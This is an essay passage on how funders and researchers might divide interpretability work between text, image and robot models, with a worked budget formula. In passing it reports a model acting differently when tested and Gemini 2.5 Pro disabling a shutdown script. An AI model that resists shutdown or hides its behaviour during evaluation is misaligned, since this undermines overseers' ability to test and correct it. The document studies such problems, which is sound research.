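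Research on model internals has its own problems with usefulness. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to ICML's 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough. They also cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. They describe successes too, including one from robotics. Agia and co-authors (2025) estimated how each recorded demonstration affected a robot's performance, removed the harmful ones, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

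Researchers can test whether explanations are useless everywhere or only in some settings. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, recommends comparing people with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. For instance, two groups of radiologists could read the same scans with the same AI marks, some of them wrong, while only one group also sees saliency maps. If that group catches more of the wrong marks, the maps help. Similar tests with people who supervise coding agents or robots would show whether modality makes a difference.

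Another reason Google DeepMind's team doesn't start from modality is that it prefers to start from a safety problem. The researchers choose an intermediate goal that would make future AI safer, then choose a task on current models that measures progress towards it. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the goal was to stop models from acting differently when tested, and the task was to suppress that behaviour in a model that already showed it.

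The researchers then start with the simplest methods. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning, which suggested a conflict between finishing its maths problems and allowing the shutdown. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

Researchers who start from a problem can still end up studying images. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) studies safety probes inside models that handle pictures and text. It reports the rate of false alarms at a fixed setting, because people would have to review whatever such a probe flags. A robot that reaches for an object's old position would be an equally concrete problem. Modality also affects which simple methods are available.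 A model that outputs only movements has no written reasoning to read, so researchers may have to look at its internals sooner.

Critics think this approach is bad for science. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a forum post, argues that interpretability methods require more resources than simple ones but face the same tests, so work survives if it scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

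Google DeepMind's team allows for curiosity-driven research, but recommends exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests whether the insight is real. That may suit language models, but the student in the earlier example needed six weeks to write code for a new kind of model. A strict two-week limit would rule out unfamiliar modalities. The team says the right period depends on how long experiments take, so it should be much longer for robots.

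Starting from a problem therefore seems the best advice for someone choosing a project. It helps less with dividing a budget, since a funder will receive good proposals on text, images and robots and can't pay for all of them.

### What one more unit of work is worth

To divide a budget, a funder can estimate how much good one more unit of work would do in each modality:

value of one more unit ≈ stakes × (1 − transfer) ÷ existing effort

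Stakes are the harm that better explanations could help prevent. Transfer is the share of what researchers need to know about a modality that they can already learn from work on others. Dividing by existing effort, E, accounts for diminishing returns. If every doubling of effort brings the same gain, as in the logarithmic case earlier, one more unit adds about 1/E.

Here is an invented example in which each unit of effort is one full-time researcher.

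| Modality | Stakes | Transfer | Researchers | Value of one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 60 | 0 | 70 | 0.86 |
| Images, if much carries over | 25 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Images, if little carries over | 25 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.88 |

The ranking depends on transfer, which nobody has measured. One more researcher does more good on images if transfer is below 0.31, and on text if it is above. If audio and action together have the remaining 15 points of stakes and 10 researchers, one more researcher does more good on them than on text whenever transfer is below 0.43.

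The ranking alone can overstate the case for moving people, because each move lowers the value of the next. The best split is where one more researcher would add as much value in text as in images. With transfer at 0.3, reaching that split takes moving only a third of one researcher's time from text to images. With no transfer, six or seven of the 70 text researchers should move to images. With transfer at 0.8, 13 of the 20 image researchers should move to text. In this example, a wrong guess about transfer matters much more in one direction than in the other.

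Tractability, or how much a unit of work achieves, can be included as another factor. Tracing circuits through images, for example, still takes a lot of manual work. If a month of work on images achieves 70% as much as a month on text, the 0.88 falls to 0.61 and text is ahead again.

The formula leaves out some of the value of text research. It gives images credit for what researchers have already learned from text, but gives the next text study no credit for what it will teach about images. To include this, suppose each text researcher also counts as t image researchers. The total value is then

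60 log T + 25 log(I + tT),

where T and I are the numbers of text and image researchers. With 70 and 20 of them, one more image researcher beats one more text researcher only if t is below about 0.09, much lower than the earlier threshold of 0.31. Discoveries about images can help with text too, as the early work on circuits did, and counting that would raise the threshold somewhat.

Dividing by existing effort can also be misleading when a field is very small. Hardly anyone studies the internals of screen agents, so the result is enormous, even though the first researcher might spend a year building tools and discover nothing. That result is enough to justify funding a trial project, but not moving a whole team.

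The formula also ignores other ways of preventing the same harm. If better testing could deal with 60% of the image stakes, only 10 of the 25 points would remain, and the value with transfer at 0.3 would fall from 0.88 to 0.35. The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, although a specialist in medical scans may achieve little in her first year on language models.

The estimates are most useful after some cheaper checks. A reasonable order is:

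1. Name a failure, and the person who would act on an explanation of it.
2. Ask whether testing, better data or a changed prompt would fix it for less.
3. Try an existing text method on the system for a few weeks.
4. If that fails, estimate stakes, transfer, effort and tractability, and find out which estimate could reverse the ranking.
5. Spend a little on measuring that estimate, then move a few people and calculate again.

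In the example, a team could measure transfer by checking how many findings from text studies also hold when the input is a picture. If three out of ten held, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, a range too wide to settle whether to move effort. Testing a hundred findings would narrow the range to about 20 points, enough to distinguish 30% from 80% but not from 35%. The smaller difference matters little for this decision, because few researchers would need to move at either 30% or 35%.

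### What each group can change

AI companies have the most options because they have both the models and the logs. They could publish how often their agents receive screenshots, which would replace the weakest numbers in any comparison of research with use. They can also study models before release, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and extend those audits to agents that act on screenshots. Releasing weights would let other researchers study the models too. Access to model internals allowed Wulff and Cangelosi, and Grant's team, to examine π0.5 and GR00T.

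Outsiders don't have access to the internals of most leading commercial agents. Orgad and colleagues note that fear of the most powerful models motivates much of the research, even though most of its methods work only on models with public weights. Google DeepMind's team attributes part of the success of Anthropic's researchers to being among the first to look inside new models and to having private training records. An outsider can edit a screenshot and see whether a closed agent clicks somewhere else, but can't trace why. Model size is also a barrier. Barez and colleagues report that one detailed method for tracing circuits can take thousands of hours of chip time for a model with nine billion weights. David Bau, a speaker at the CVPR workshop, leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project to help scientists study large models, but shared computing doesn't give them access to the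 internals of closed models.

Funders can pay for work that doesn't help researchers publish. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, the US National Science Foundation, and a US government health research programme on safe and explainable AI all supported researchers on the paper by Orgad and colleagues. Such funders could pay for labelled video, tests with radiologists, or repeating text studies on images. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone planning a large investment in mechanistic interpretability first estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the money. For an AI that reads medical scans, the comparison should include spending the money on a clinical trial.

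Workshop organisers influence what people submit. ICML's 2025 workshop asked for actionable work, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop partly around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious research. The CVPR organisers planned a tutorial for newcomers. Organisers could ask every submitter which modalities the model takes in and puts out. This would take almost no effort and would clarify many of the papers whose unclear titles make current counts so uncertain. Reviewers could also ask whether a simpler method works as well, a comparison that Orgad and colleagues want as standard.

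A single researcher can't change how the field divides its effort but can take advantage of it. Google DeepMind's team advises looking for problems that suit the researcher's skills and for less explored settings, which offer more easy discoveries. For example, Grant suggests checking whether robots still reach for an object's old position when their models revise each action several times. A student without a robot could begin in simulation.

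### Signs of a wrong decision

Anyone who moves research effort should write down beforehand what would change their mind. Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders shows why. The team spent much of 2024 on them and made their reconstructions of activations more accurate, but it couldn't tell how useful that accuracy was. It learned far more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks, where they often did no better than simpler tools, and it then cut back on the work. The team thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had tested on such tasks from the start.

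A move to images or robots would look mistaken if the new studies mostly rediscovered what text studies had already shown, because findings from text would then transfer better than the people who moved had assumed. It would also look mistaken if better training data or ordinary testing kept fixing failures before interpretability research did. The new work probably isn't helping robot engineers if, after several years, they have never cited it for changing how they train, design or evaluate a model. Orgad and colleagues cite Mosbach and co-authors (2024), who found that most citations of interpretability papers don't credit them with such a change.

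Staying with text would look wrong if investigators repeatedly traced serious failures to the handling of a picture or a sound and had no tools to go further. Another bad sign would be text methods that passed their tests on typed prompts but failed when the same agent worked from screenshots. Barez and colleagues warn that such failures can be silent, since a probe or steering method that stops working doesn't raise an error. A company that relies on a text-trained probe to monitor a screen agent should therefore keep a set of screenshots that ought to trigger the probe, and retest it on them after every update.
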